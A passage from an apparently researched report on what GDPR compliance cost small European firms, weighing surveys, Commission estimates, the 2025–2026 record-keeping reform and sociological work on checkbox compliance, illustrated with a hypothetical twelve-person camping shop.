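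## What GDPR compliance cost small firms

Like the general AI frameworks, the GDPR left each small firm to work out how it applied to its own customer list, payroll and website. No statistics office has measured what that cost. Organisations with a stake in the answer have run surveys, the European Commission has estimated the cost of one piece of the paperwork, and a few economists have inferred the cost from changes in firms' data and profits.

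### What small firms said they spent

GDPR.eu's *Millions of small businesses aren't GDPR compliant, our survey finds* (2019) surveyed 716 small-business leaders in Spain, the United Kingdom, France and Ireland a year after the law took effect. Over half said their firm had spent between €1,000 and €50,000 on compliance, including consultants and technology.

That range is too wide to be of much use. If the camping shop has a turnover of €3 million a year and keeps 4% of it, its annual profit is €120,000. A bill of €1,000 would be an annoyance, but €50,000 would take more than 40% of that profit.

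The answers may also be unreliable. Proton, a Swiss company that sells encrypted email, runs GDPR.eu with some EU research funding, and the survey also asked about encrypted email. About two thirds of respondents said they used an end-to-end encrypted service, but only about 9% of those people could name it. Some answered "Mailchimp" or "Dropbox", which are not encrypted email services, and seven Irish respondents named Reddit as their encrypted cloud storage. People this unsure about their email could easily overestimate or underestimate a year or two of scattered spending. Most respondents did not expect the GDPR to slow their firm's growth, which suggests that few had paid anything near €50,000.

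In interviews, by contrast, owners of small firms could hardly name any extra cost. Both findings could be true. An owner who hires a consultant remembers the invoice, but one who writes the privacy notice personally has no bill to add up. A low figure could also mean that the firm did very little to comply, and the figure alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

### How firms rate the effort

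Larger surveys asked how much effort compliance takes, but not how much it costs in euros. For *Making data protection practicable and legally certain* (2024), the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) surveyed more than 4,900 companies of all sizes. Of the firms with up to 19 staff, 24% called the expense and effort "extreme".

| Staff | Little | Proportionate | Great | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
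| 1–19 | 5% | 20% | 51% | 24% |
| 20–249 | 2% | 19% | 58% | 21% |
| 250–999 | 1% | 20% | 61% | 18% |
| More than 1,000 | 1% | 19% | 60% | 20% |

The 24% is the highest figure in its column, but not by much. Slightly fewer of the smallest firms than of the largest answered "great" or "extreme", 75% against 80%. The smallest firms are also the most likely to report little effort. Perhaps some of them have a simple business, and others have done little to comply.

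DIHK ran the survey to prepare its position for the EU's 2024 review of the GDPR, and it used the results to ask for relief for smaller firms. Companies that were annoyed with the law had more reason to respond, so the reported level of complaint is probably too high. The comparison between firm sizes should be less biased, unless annoyed small firms were much more likely to respond than annoyed large ones.

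Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, found even more complaints in *Data Protection in the German Economy* (2026), which reports a representative telephone survey of 603 companies from the summer of 2025. Of these, 44% called the compliance effort "very high" and 53% "rather high", which together make up the 97% often cited in debates about reforming the law. One per cent called it "rather low" and none chose "very low".

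Part of the gap between 97% and DIHK's 77% for all firms probably comes from the answer choices. DIHK's respondents could call the effort "proportionate", and a fifth did. Bitkom's scale has no middle option, so a manager who found the work considerable but reasonable would probably have chosen "rather high". Bitkom also lobbies for a looser GDPR, and some of its respondents were data protection officers, whose job is GDPR compliance.

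The bigger problem with using Bitkom's figures for small firms is that Bitkom surveys only companies with at least 20 staff, so the camping shop, with twelve, could not have taken part. The cut-off matters because German firms must appoint a data protection officer once at least 20 people regularly process personal data by computer. Many of the firms Bitkom surveys therefore have to employ or hire a specialist, which a shop of twelve does not.

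Bitkom's numbers are more useful for tracking change over time, since it has asked similar firms similar questions for a decade. According to Bitkom's *Ten Years of GDPR* (2026), 25% of companies in 2016 expected the law to complicate their business processes. In 2025, 81% said it did. The share reporting that their workload had grown since the law took effect rose from 71% in 2020 to 84% in 2024. At least in firms of this size, compliance did not get easier after the first year or two, the way a one-off adjustment would.

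### Why a fixed cost weighs more on a small firm

Some compliance work is about the same for a firm of any size. Someone has to read the rules, write a privacy notice and check the contract with the company that sends the newsletter, whether the newsletter goes to 2,000 people or 2 million. Other work grows with the firm, such as training staff. If F is the fixed part, v the cost for each employee and n the number of employees, then

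cost per employee = F/n + v

As the firm grows, F/n shrinks towards zero, leaving only v. The table below uses illustrative figures: a fixed cost of €10,000, a further cost of €50 per employee, turnover of €250,000 per employee, and profit of 4% of turnover.

| Staff | Total cost | Cost per employee | Share of a year's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | €10,600 | €883 | 8.8% |
| 120 | €16,000 | €133 | 1.3% |
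| 1,200 | €70,000 | €58 | 0.6% |

The chain with 1,200 staff pays almost seven times as much as the camping shop in total, but the shop pays about fifteen times as large a share of its profit.

Large firms do not really pay the same fixed cost, though, because they have more systems, more suppliers and often several countries' authorities to deal with. This may be why DIHK's large companies complain roughly as much as its small ones. The formula also assumes that the small firm does the whole job. A firm that downloads a privacy notice and does nothing else has an F close to zero, so it avoids most of the burden, but its customers lose most of the protection the law was meant to give them.

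### The record of processing

The record of processing was the most frequently named burden in both German surveys. In DIHK's, where firms could pick up to four, 45% chose it, just ahead of privacy notices at 44% and technical and organisational measures at 41%. In Bitkom's, 73% named it. The record is also the only duty here for which the Commission has published a sum.

For each use of personal data, the firm has to record the purpose, the kinds of people and data involved, who receives the data, whether any of it leaves the EU and, where possible, when the data will be deleted and how it is kept secure. The camping shop would need roughly ten entries, for orders, payments, help-desk messages, the newsletter, website statistics, supplier contacts, payroll, sick notes, job applications and the warehouse cameras. If each took an hour, mostly spent finding out where a supplier stores the data,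 the first version would take about ten hours. After that, the owner would have to update the record only when the shop changed how it handled personal data. Switching on the help-desk agent would require an update, because messages and order details would then go to the company that runs the model.

In May 2025 the European Commission estimated what small firms would save each year if most of them could drop this record. The calculation goes as follows:

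1. The EU has around 26 million SMEs, and about 62% of enterprises have no employees. The other 38%, or about 10 million, must process employees' data regularly.
2. About 90% of these, or 9 million, do nothing with personal data that is likely to be "high risk".
3. Half of the 9 million, or 4.5 million, spend half an hour a year on the record, mainly updating one that already exists.
4. An hour costs €29.40.

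The saving is then €29.40 × 0.5 × 4.5 million, or about €66 million a year, which is €14.70 for each firm that saves money.

The first step has some statistical backing, but the second and third do not. The Commission admits that there is "no factual data" behind the assumption that most SMEs would qualify and that half of them spend half an hour. The result depends heavily on these guesses. If all 9 million firms spent two hours a year, the total would be €529 million, eight times as much. The Commission also acknowledges that the figure from the first step is too low, because many firms without employees regularly process customers' data and must also keep a record.

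The Commission's estimate of half an hour a year is hard to reconcile with the surveys. Hardly anyone would name a €14.70 task as the law's greatest burden, even allowing for the larger firms in Bitkom's survey. The Commission may be counting upkeep and leaving out the work of writing the first version. Firms asked about "documentation" may also be thinking of phone calls to suppliers and arguments about what the law requires. Many small firms may never have kept a record, in which case abolishing the requirement would save them nothing. The Commission notes that the record supports compliance with the rest of the law, so dropping it could lead to other costs, such as fines or damages.

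### The exemption and its reform

The exemption for organisations with fewer than 250 staff, which include nearly every business in Europe, covers only occasional, low-risk processing, so it doesn't apply to the camping shop's payroll or daily orders. It also excludes sensitive data such as health information, so even one sick note from a warehouse worker has to go into the record.

The shop could leave something like a one-off prize draw at a trade fair out of its records, but working that out would take the owner longer than writing the extra line. DIHK reports that firms rarely use the exemption. The European Data Protection Board, which includes the national authorities, came close to agreeing. In the board's *Targeted modifications of the GDPR* (2025), its chair, Anu Talus, conceded that the exemption "did not always achieve its goal".

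In May 2025 the Commission proposed raising the staff limit for the record-keeping exemption from 250 to 750 and requiring exempt firms to keep a record only for processing likely to result in a high risk. The data protection authorities supported the aim but asked why the limit should be 750 when an earlier plan had set it at 500. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then backed a higher limit. In late November 2026 Parliament voted for 1,000 staff, with the record still required for high-risk processing, according to Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD : le registre allégé pour les entreprises* (2026). The vote was part of a package of four bills, each passed with between 572 and 627 votes, according to První zprávy's *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky* (2026).

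The reform is not yet law. European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026), updated on 27 November, states that the package will come into force after the Council, which represents the governments, formally adopts it. There was no report of adoption by early December. The Council is unlikely to refuse, since the two sides agreed on the text in June, but the old exemption applies until the package comes into force.

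Raising the staff limit to 1,000, the change that drew the headlines, would not help a firm of twelve, which was always under the limit. Small firms would benefit from replacing "occasional" with "high risk", because payroll and ordinary orders would no longer trigger the record-keeping duty. The Commission estimates that small firms would save €66 million a year. Under its original limit of 750, companies just above SME size would save about €560,000 a year in total, less than 1% of that amount.

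The camping shop might still not benefit, because of its agent. High risk here is judged by the same test that determines whether a firm must do a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the dangers to the people concerned. The German authorities' joint list of cases that need such an assessment includes customer support run by artificial intelligence. If the shop were in Germany, it could still have to keep records for its help desk because of the agent, while a competitor who answers emails by hand would not.

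The exemption also saves less than it may seem to, because the other duties stay. A customer can still ask for all of her data or for its deletion, and the owner then needs to know that it is in the order database, the help desk and the newsletter tool. The EDPB gives this as a reason to keep some kind of record. Many firms will need a simple list anyway, though they could write it in any form.

### What happened to firms' data and profits

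Surveys rely on what managers say about costs. Economists have tried to avoid this by comparing firms affected by the GDPR with similar unaffected firms, before and after 2018.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. After the GDPR took effect, European firms cut the data they stored by 26% and their data processing by 15% compared with similar American firms. Processing fell along with storage because firms need data and computing together, so when data become more expensive to hold, extra computing power is a poor substitute.

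From the size of these cuts, Demirer and colleagues estimated that the GDPR had the same effect on firms' behavior as a 20% average increase in the cost of data. The 20% represents the whole burden of holding personal data under the law, including consent forms, deletion requests and legal risk, rather than a price firms were charged.

The effect on a firm's total costs depends on how much it spends on data. For a small price change,

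rise in total cost ≈ share of costs spent on data × 20%

A software company that spends 10% of its costs on data would see its total costs rise by about 2%. If the camping shop spends €5,000 of its nearly €3 million in annual costs on data, its costs rise by €1,000, or about 0.03%. Demirer and colleagues also find that the effect on production costs varies widely between industries. Their sample consists of firms that buy cloud computing directly, so it would not include a shop whose data sit inside a help-desk subscription. Such a shop would pay for the increase through a slightly higher subscription price, if at all.

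*The GDPR Effect* (Frey and Presidente, 2022) examines company profits and sales across 61 countries and 34 industries. It measures a company's exposure to the law by how much its industry sold to consumers in the EU, since companies outside Europe must also comply if they target people there. Exposed companies lost about 8% of their profits and 2% of their sales. Large technology companies were hardly affected, while profits at small technology companies fell by almost twice the average.

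Lost sales alone could explain why profits fell 8% while sales fell 2%, so the difference is not necessarily what firms spent on compliance. A company with sales of €100, costs of €60 that vary with sales, and €30 of rent and salaries makes a profit of €10. If it loses €2 of sales, it saves only €1.20 of costs, so its profit drops by €0.80, or 8%. This could happen without any spending on lawyers. For example, the company's newsletter might reach fewer people because it had to ask for consent.

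The difference by size is the finding that matters for small firms, and it is consistent with a fixed cost. It does not carry over easily to a shop, because technology companies often depend on personal data in a way that a business selling tents does not. Research on company accounts also tends to miss the smallest firms, since many of them publish only a balance sheet. I would not be surprised if the average small retailer's loss were well below 8%, but neither study can show it.

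### Money, time or uncertainty

Money came well down the list when Bitkom asked its companies what made data protection hard, although it is the obstacle people usually have in mind when they talk about small firms and regulation. Companies could choose several answers.

| Obstacle | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about what exactly the GDPR requires | 76% | 82% |
| Changes to IT and systems take a lot of time | 56% | 50% |
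| Making complex requirements clear to employees | 53% | 46% |
| Lack of qualified staff | 32% | 38% |
| Lack of money | 34% | 31% |

Managers find it easier to blame an unclear law than their own company, and an association that wants the law changed has no reason to discourage that answer. Only 12% named a lack of support inside the company, which seems low for a survey whose respondents included managing directors. Still, the gap between 82% and 31% is large, and DIHK found something similar with a different sample, in which only 5% of the firms that could answer its question on legal uncertainty saw none. 71% of firms wanted the data protection authorities to give clearer and more practical guidance, and 55% wanted more templates and checklists.

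Uncertainty did not fall with experience either. Bitkom's figure for it was 35% in 2017, a year before the law applied, and 65% by the second quarter of 2018. Some of the early rise must come from firms discovering how much they did not know. After that, the law kept changing. In July 2020 the EU's highest court struck down the Privacy Shield, which many firms relied on to send data to the United States. A shop with an American newsletter tool could have done everything right in June and been in doubt by August, without changing anything. The share of companies that considered the GDPR fully or largely implemented fell from 67% in 2019 to 57% in 2020.

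Uncertainty about the law costs firms time and money. In Bitkom's 2025 survey, 57% of companies named clarifying the legal requirements among the tasks that take the most effort, and 62% thought German companies overdo data protection for fear of breaking the law. An owner who doesn't know whether a cookie banner is good enough can spend an afternoon reading, pay someone for help, or leave it and hope, and only the first two show up as costs in surveys.

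None of this shows how much each of the three obstacles mattered to firms with fewer than 20 staff. I'd guess time mattered more to them than to Bitkom's companies, because the person who has to understand the law usually also orders the stock and signs the wages. Paying for help would have saved some of that time, but an owner who doesn't know what the law requires can't tell whether a €1,000 adviser has got it right.

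## What small firms did: documents and practice

An owner who can't tell what the GDPR requires can still get a privacy notice in an afternoon. Suppose the owner of the camping shop copied one from a larger competitor in May 2018. In the notice, the shop promises to delete customers' messages after two years, but nobody has deleted one since, so this is checkbox compliance. A rival that deletes its old messages every January may have exactly the same notice, so the notice alone doesn't show whether a shop deletes them.

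Checkbox compliance means doing the paperwork without the practice it describes. A shop with no privacy notice also breaks the law, but it isn't an example of checkbox compliance because it hasn't done the paperwork. A good many small firms seem to have skipped both the paperwork and the practice.

### Why organisations keep rules they don't follow

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) offer an explanation for checkbox compliance in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argue that schools, hospitals and companies keep adding departments, programmes and written procedures that have little to do with the daily work because society treats such things as the mark of a proper organisation. Having them gives an organisation legitimacy, resources and some protection against a charge of negligence, whether or not they improve the work.

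General rules often fit particular jobs badly, so an organisation that enforced all its own rules would keep disrupting its own work. Meyer and Rowan describe a solution they call "decoupling", in which the organisation keeps its formal structure, lets staff do the work as the job demands, and avoids checking too closely whether the two match. In their example, hospitals count treatments and try to ignore cure rates. This can work without anyone lying, as long as people inside and outside the organisation assume good faith.

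They did not think every organisation behaves like this. Where customers can easily judge the product, survival depends on efficiency and there is less room for ceremony. Most of the camping shop's business is like this, since a customer soon finds out whether the tent leaks. But she can't see whether the shop deleted her messages, or who at the newsletter company can read her address, so on data protection a small retailer is in much the same position as a school.

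Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, applied similar ideas to American civil rights law in *Working Law* (2016). According to the summary of the book in *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), employers responded to the law with policies and procedures that appear to prohibit discrimination but do little to change it. Edelman calls these symbolic structures. She argues that judges gradually came to accept them as evidence of compliance, and that employers therefore shaped what the law meant.

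Waldman (2020) makes the same case about privacy law in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, concluding from interviews with engineers, privacy professionals and software vendors that training sessions, audits and paper trails are taking the place of real protection. In Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019), the privacy lawyer Al Gidari disagrees that assessments aren't working. Gidari has a point, because a company that must write down why it keeps some data will occasionally find that it has no reason to. Waldman's evidence also comes from the privacy industry, whose customers are mostly larger companies, whereas a firm of twelve people has no training programme that could become a formality.

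*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) sets out the version of the theory that fits small firms best. It distinguishes two gaps. In a gap between policy and practice, an organisation has a rule and doesn't carry it out, as with the shop's undeleted messages. In a gap between means and ends, the organisation carries out the rule, but this does little for the rule's purpose. The shop would have this second gap if the bookkeeper updated the record of processing every quarter but nobody opened it when a customer asked for deletion. Bromley and Powell argue that the second gap, though less familiar, has become the more common one, and that it diverts resources from an organisation's real goals.

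Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, looked for both gaps in mostly small organisations. They interviewed the leaders of 200 non-profits around San Francisco, about half of which had annual budgets below $200,000, and asked whether they had a strategic plan. Ninety-three had one or were writing their first, though what the directors called a plan varied enormously. Some organisations never carried out their plans, and the reason could be a lack of will or capacity.

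For a shop, limited capacity is a better explanation than the pursuit of legitimacy. Meyer and Rowan's organisations avoid inspection because it would embarrass them. The owner of the camping shop intends to delete the old messages but does not get to it once the summer rush starts.

### The STAR II study

The closest look at ordinary small firms in the GDPR's first year comes from STAR II, a project that the EU co-funded and Hungary's data protection authority coordinated. Barnard-Wills, Cochrane and colleagues (2019), in *Report on the SME experience of the GDPR*, combined three methods:

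- They interviewed representatives of 22 associations with small firms among their members, after approaching 96. Most were national bodies, and five covered the whole of Europe.
- They ran an online survey of small firms from December 2018 to June 2019. It drew 119 visits, and between 52 and 60 people answered a typical question.
- They met eleven small firms face to face in the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Greece and Poland. The firms worked in fields such as childcare, pharmacy, transport, retail, beauty and wine-growing.

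About half of the eleven firms had done nothing to prepare for the GDPR. The others had taken steps such as auditing their data, signing agreements with partners, updating software, tightening security or hiring an outside company to handle data protection. Only the agreements were purely paperwork. In this tiny group, the main difference was between firms that acted and firms that did not, and there was less evidence of firms complying only on paper. However, people may remember installing a lock better than adding a privacy notice, so paperwork could be underreported.

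Barnard-Wills and colleagues suggest that awareness "might be less of a problem" than capacity. Several associations told them that members knew roughly what the law was about, but that this awareness did not lead to action. One association estimated that half of its industry did not comply. In both the survey and the interviews, firms struggled to work out what they had to change, design new processes and get staff to see the point. A Danish firm in tourism and entertainment reported spending "a huge amount of time" learning the rules and looking for guidance.

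One association described its typical member as very small, not very good with computers, and doing all its paperwork in Outlook, PowerPoint and Excel. Another interviewee complained that the authorities write guidance for companies with a specialist or two, not for people "doing paperwork late at night at the kitchen table". By these accounts, the obstacle is a lack of time after the day's work.

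The conclusion about capacity relies heavily on the associations, which is a weakness. The researchers suspected that the 22 associations that agreed to talk were more active on data protection than the 74 that did not, and the associations believed that their members were better informed than other firms. Lack of awareness could be a bigger part of the problem for firms that belong to no association.

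Owners can also be aware of a law and wrong about it. The associations listed mistaken beliefs they kept meeting among members: that the GDPR didn't apply to them, that only big companies get big fines, that firms always need a person's consent to use data, and that the whole thing was over after May 2018. A survey would count an owner who held the last of these beliefs as aware of the GDPR.

In the report, one association said that some firms became very focused on the privacy policy on their website and made no effort to understand the data they were processing, a close match for checkbox compliance. This is plausible, but it is one association's impression of its members, and the researchers didn't compare any firm's policy with its data.

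### How volunteers distort a survey

STAR II asked small firms similar questions online and in person, so it shows how much the answers depend on how firms are recruited.

| | Online survey | Face-to-face interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Had contacted their data protection authority | 57% | 1 in 10 |
| Familiarity with the GDPR | Nearly all at least "somewhat familiar" | Several knew nothing of its principles |
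| Awareness of the authority | Almost 60% had seen an advert or campaign | Little idea of what it does |
| Kind of firm | Leaning towards technology | Closer to small firms in general |

If 57% of all small firms had contacted their authority, the chance that no more than one of ten randomly chosen firms had done so would be about 0.3%. So the two figures almost certainly describe different kinds of firm.

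A little algebra shows how strong the distortion had to be. Let p be the share of all small firms that had contacted the authority, and suppose such firms were r times as likely as others to fill in the survey. The share among the respondents is then

s = rp / (rp + 1 − p)

With p = 10% and s = 57%, r is about 12. That is high, but how firms heard about the survey likely explains some of it. Of the 84 respondents who gave a country, 34 were in Denmark, where an association of small firms had promoted the survey, and 29 were in Hungary, whose authority was running the project. Some of the Hungarian firms probably heard about the survey from the authority they had written to.

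The interviews are not a solid basis either, since one firm in ten is compatible with a true share of 30%, and r would then be only about 3. But even a factor of 3 turns 30% into 57%. The researchers recommend using the survey for ideas, not for rankings. An online questionnaire about AI risk frameworks would be skewed in the same way, because it would mostly reach owners who already have one.

### What people in small firms told interviewers

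Sirur, Nurse and Webb (2018), in *Are we there yet?*, interviewed twelve people at length around the time the GDPR took effect, nearly all of whom had worked on implementing it. Large organisations and small security firms found compliance reasonable and doable. Other small firms struggled, above all with mapping their data, which means finding out where personal data comes in, where it goes and who stores it. Interviews like these can't show how many firms had the same trouble.

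Large and small firms read the same words differently. The GDPR asks for "appropriate" security measures, and a security executive at a Fortune 500 company liked the word because it makes a firm think about its own risks, but some small firms found such language unclear. A company with a security department can work out which settings are "appropriate", while a small one may have to ask the regulator. The firms in this study relied heavily on the British regulator's guidance, which they thought came late.

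Most of the twelve came from the researchers' own professional circles. Six had worked at small or medium-sized firms, but judging by their job descriptions, only two of those firms were outside security and privacy, and both made software. The finding that ordinary small firms struggled therefore rests on very few people. It still agrees with what a quite different group, pharmacies and childcare providers, reported in STAR II.

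Norval, Janssen and colleagues (2021), in *Data protection and tech startups*, interviewed people at 15 British technology start-ups and found a gap between how the firms approached data protection and what the GDPR requires. The founders misunderstood the law rather than simply ignoring it, and the researchers call for more support and more scrutiny. Start-ups that build their own software should find it easier than a beauty salon to say where their data is stored, so other small firms may have even more difficulty.

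The most useful of these studies for comparing documents with practice is *A Mixed-method Study on Security and Privacy Practices in Danish Companies* (Dalela, Giallorenzo and colleagues, 2021). The researchers surveyed 107 people in the second half of 2020, 60 of them in firms with up to 250 staff, and interviewed eleven. They asked only the 43 respondents responsible for security or privacy about the GDPR. In small firms, 74% of these respondents said the company had changed how it informs people about data collection, compared with 84% in large ones. But almost half of those in small firms reported no change in how the company stores data, shares it, or gives people control over it.

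This looks like a gap between policy and practice, in which firms rewrote their privacy notices without changing how they stored data. However, the GDPR lists exactly what a firm must tell people, so nearly every firm needed a new notice in 2018, while those that already stored data carefully may have had nothing to change. The sample was also small, and most of the companies worked in software and technology. Two or three different answers would have moved the figure for small firms by roughly ten points.

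The interviews support the less innocent explanation for some companies. A few interviewees said the GDPR had changed nothing because their company sold only to other businesses or had outsourced its data. One senior manager said "we don't carry any data", although every company with a payroll holds personal data. Dalela and colleagues found that many senior managers did not know what can count as personal data. Managers also tended to trust that their developers were handling privacy, while one developer doubted that anyone at the company was responsible for it.

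In the British and Irish interviews for *It may be a pain in the backside but* (Buckley, Caulfield and Becker, 2021), the managers of the small and medium-sized firms all thought they had outsourced responsibility for security to the company they paid for GDPR services. But under the GDPR, a firm that decides what personal data is used for stays responsible when a supplier processes it. The camping shop could make the same mistake about its help-desk software, which stores messages on someone else's servers in a database the owner has never seen.

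### What outsiders could observe

Self-reports depend on respondents' memory, honesty and understanding of what counts as data. Researchers can avoid relying on these by looking at what companies publish, or by asking a company for something the law obliges it to provide.

*We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling, Utz and colleagues, 2019) tracked the 500 most popular websites in each of the 28 countries then in the EU, 6,579 sites in all, from December 2017 to October 2018. By the end of May 2018, 84.5% had a privacy policy. Of the sites that already had one, 72.6% updated it close to the GDPR deadline, and changes slowed after May. *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2020) compared old and new versions of 6,278 English-language policies. The new versions were considerably longer and covered more of what companies do with data,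 but many still omitted points the GDPR requires or covered more practices by being vaguer.

Other comparisons had similar results. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) reviewed research up to March 2022. One study it covered found that the wording of privacy policies had clearly improved but was weak in areas such as people's rights over their data. Another examined 31 health apps for wearable devices and found policies that claimed compliance but were deliberately vague about why the app used the data. A third tested the readability of 300 popular websites' policies, and nearly 97% scored below the recommended level.

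A website can improve its privacy policy without changing its practices. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) came closer to measuring practice by counting the outside technology companies, such as advertising and analytics services, that more than 27,000 top websites load when somebody visits. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the number fell by 15% for visitors in the EU. The new policies stayed up, but by the end of 2018, about seven months later, the overall drop had disappeared, although some of the drop lasted among advertising companies, which regulators were watching most closely.

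None of this research is about small firms. The most popular websites in a country belong mostly to large publishers, shops and technology companies, and the camping shop would not be among them. I expect small firms' websites to look worse, because nobody there has the job of writing policies, but popular sites also have far more advertising partners to drop or keep.

Much of the evidence on GDPR compliance concerns privacy policies, which a firm can copy and paste. Li and colleagues point out that researchers have chosen what to study largely by how easy the data is to collect, and privacy policies are on public web pages. They found very few studies of security or impact assessments, and none of several other parts of the law.

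Requests for personal data are a better test of a firm's practice, because the firm can't answer one with a policy. It has to find the person's data in its systems and check that the person asking is the customer. Similarly, a €51 refund request shows whether an agent's €50 cap is enforced.

For *How do app vendors respond to subject access requests?* (2020), Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann sent subject access requests to the vendors of 225 mobile apps popular in Germany, in three rounds between 2015 and 2019. Depending on the round, 19% to 26% of vendors could not be reached or didn't reply, and only 15% to 53% fulfilled the request. The share that fulfilled it fell again between the GDPR's start and the last round. Some replies contained misleading statements. The researchers expect poor results as long as companies take requests by email and handle them by hand, as nearly any small firm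 would.

In their 2019 paper *GDPArrrrr*, James Pavur and Casey Knerr showed that answering a request for personal data can be worse than ignoring it. Pavur wrote to about 150 organisations pretending to be Knerr, his fiancée, and asked for all her data. Of the 83 that held some, 24% sent it without properly checking who was asking. Pavur told the BBC that very large companies, especially in technology, did well, small ones tended to ignore the letter, and the failures were concentrated among medium-sized companies that knew about the GDPR but had no special process for requests. This is an impression from a single experiment, not a measured comparison, but it fits the interviews.

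The last piece of outside evidence is *GDPR: a culture of non-compliance?*, a survey of more than 1,000 data protection professionals published in January 2024 by noyb, the Austrian privacy group that Max Schrems founded. About 74% thought that an authority walking into an average company would find "relevant violations". The respondents see the files and have little reason to make their own profession look bad. But noyb campaigns for tougher enforcement, and the respondents were giving opinions about other companies. The survey is also weak evidence about small firms, which seldom employ data protection professionals.

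The figure is closer than it seems to the 57% of companies that told Bitkom in 2020 they had fully or largely implemented the GDPR. A company can have largely implemented it and still have a violation that an inspector would quickly find.

### Firms that changed, and some that gained

The strongest evidence that some firms changed their practices is the 26% fall in data stored by European cloud customers, which a privacy notice could not have caused. For smaller companies, the examples of changed practice come from interviews.

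About three years after the GDPR took effect, Buckley and colleagues interviewed 14 senior managers at six companies to look for its benefits. Three of the companies were small or medium-sized: a technology firm, a publisher and a manufacturer. Of the six, two made no changes to their IT, two rebuilt their systems, one adjusted how it classified data, and one had been founded after 2018 with the GDPR in mind.

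One of those two was among the smaller firms. Its managers described a mass of spreadsheets that they had long meant to sort out. The GDPR prompted the firm to move everything to the cloud and stop using paper, and it cut its costs sharply and its headcount by two thirds. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that it could have done all this without the law, but it hadn't. The other company, a large drinks maker, combined its customer databases and added a rule that automatically deletes potential customers whom nobody has contacted for a year. The camping shop made the same kind of commitment with its two-year limit, but without software to enforce it.

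The small technology firm gained more modestly. It often bid for public contracts, and each public body used to write its own privacy requirements. The GDPR gave these bodies a common standard, which made that part of a tender a quick box-ticking exercise. This saved the firm time, even if it did not protect anyone's data.

Some changes in practice were so unremarkable that managers had forgotten them. The smaller firms first told the interviewer that the GDPR had hardly affected their marketing. As they talked, they realised that they had stopped asking customers for more information than they needed and no longer routinely wrote to lapsed customers and old enquirers. Self-reports can evidently understate good practice as well as overstate it. Collecting less data probably benefits customers more than improving the privacy notice does.

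Small firms were also the most negative about the GDPR, which they saw as overkill, and Buckley and colleagues recommend a version better suited to them. If anything, the sample leans toward firms that took the law seriously, because the managers came through the interviewer's own network, and a company that had ignored the GDPR would have had little reason to spend an hour discussing it. Three firms are enough to show that small companies can change, but not that many did.

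Sirur and colleagues' interviewees described a benefit that depended less on new systems. Organisations that managed to map their data found risky habits nobody had noticed, often because an employee had never realised that something was a problem. They found more of these habits by talking to staff about why personal data matters. A firm of twelve could have that conversation over lunch, but would find it much harder to trace the data through every supplier's systems.

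One small technology firm's customers got better control of their data when the firm's supplier added a self-service page where they could look up and correct their own details. The page handles much of the work of an access request, and the firm didn't have to build anything, write a policy, train staff or set aside time. One of Sirur's interviewees predicted in 2018 that small firms would pass some of their services to large companies that could afford to comply. Where that happens, the quality of a small firm's data protection depends mostly on what its supplier has built.

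## Templates, advisers and compliance software

A small firm can meet a rule without understanding it by using a supplier's self-service page. It can also copy a template, pay a consultant, ask a trade association or buy software that promises compliance. All of these reduce how much the owner has to read. They differ in how much of the remaining work they do, and it is usually less than the owner expects.

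### Official templates

A template from a data protection authority is free, and its wording is reliable. The French authority, for example, offers the record of processing as a spreadsheet with headings, but the owner still has to find out what belongs under them. An owner can enter "two years" as the retention period for help-desk messages in seconds, but finding the setting that deletes them, or learning that the software has none, can take an afternoon. The authority can't help with that because it doesn't know which software the firm uses.

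STAR II and the German chambers both found that small firms badly want templates, but in 2019 few data protection authorities wrote guidance for them. *Report on DPA efforts to raise awareness among SMEs on the GDPR* (Cochrane, Barnard-Wills and colleagues, 2019) collected answers from 18 authorities. Five had guidance meant for small firms, while most of the others relied on general guidance or papers on single issues such as security cameras. One authority said small firms wanted "a list of what to do and what not to do".

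Cochrane and colleagues see a mismatch between small firms, which tend to treat a legal duty as a set of steps to finish, and the GDPR, which expects them to keep monitoring what they do with personal data. A form suits the firms' approach better than the GDPR's, because an owner who has filled in every row can reasonably feel finished, and nothing in the spreadsheet prompts another review when the firm starts using an AI agent.

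Hardly anyone has checked whether the templates work. Most of the 18 authorities had done no research even on whether small firms knew the law, but Ireland's had. Between May 2017 and 2018, the share of small firms that could name three changes the GDPR made for them rose from 6% to 30%, and the share that knew about the penalties rose from 41% to 65%. The authority had invested heavily in publicity, but the press also covered the GDPR heavily that spring, and the surveys tested knowledge rather than practice. The Irish authority also reported fewer questions about direct marketing after it published guidance on the subject. Firms may have found their answers in the guidance, or they may have stopped asking once the alarm of 2018 had passed.

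Spain's data protection authority offers a free tool, Facilita, that produces documents from a firm's answers to a set of questions. *GDPRValidator*, a paper that presents a competing free tool, notes that Facilita doesn't cover high-risk uses such as health data. The questions catch some mistakes that a blank form lets through, but the tool can't check the answers. If an owner wrongly believes that the newsletter company deletes old addresses, the document will repeat the error.

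All 18 authorities ran some kind of advice line for firms that got stuck. Some took up to 30 days to answer, but small-business associations told the project that an answer is most useful within a week. Some firms would also rather not describe their problem to an authority that can fine them.

### Consultants and trade associations

A good consultant can look at the firm itself, which a template can't. At the camping shop, a consultant would sit down with the bookkeeper and the marketing employee, trace where customers' addresses go, and then write the documents. The head of SMEunited, a European association of small firms, said in a statement carried by EUbusiness that many small firms had to buy such help because the official guidelines "offer no guidance on how to apply the theory in real life". The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *The GDPR two years on* quotes nearly the same complaint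 from the small-business members of a Commission expert group. The wording is so close that both complaints may come from the same people, and neither source gives a number.

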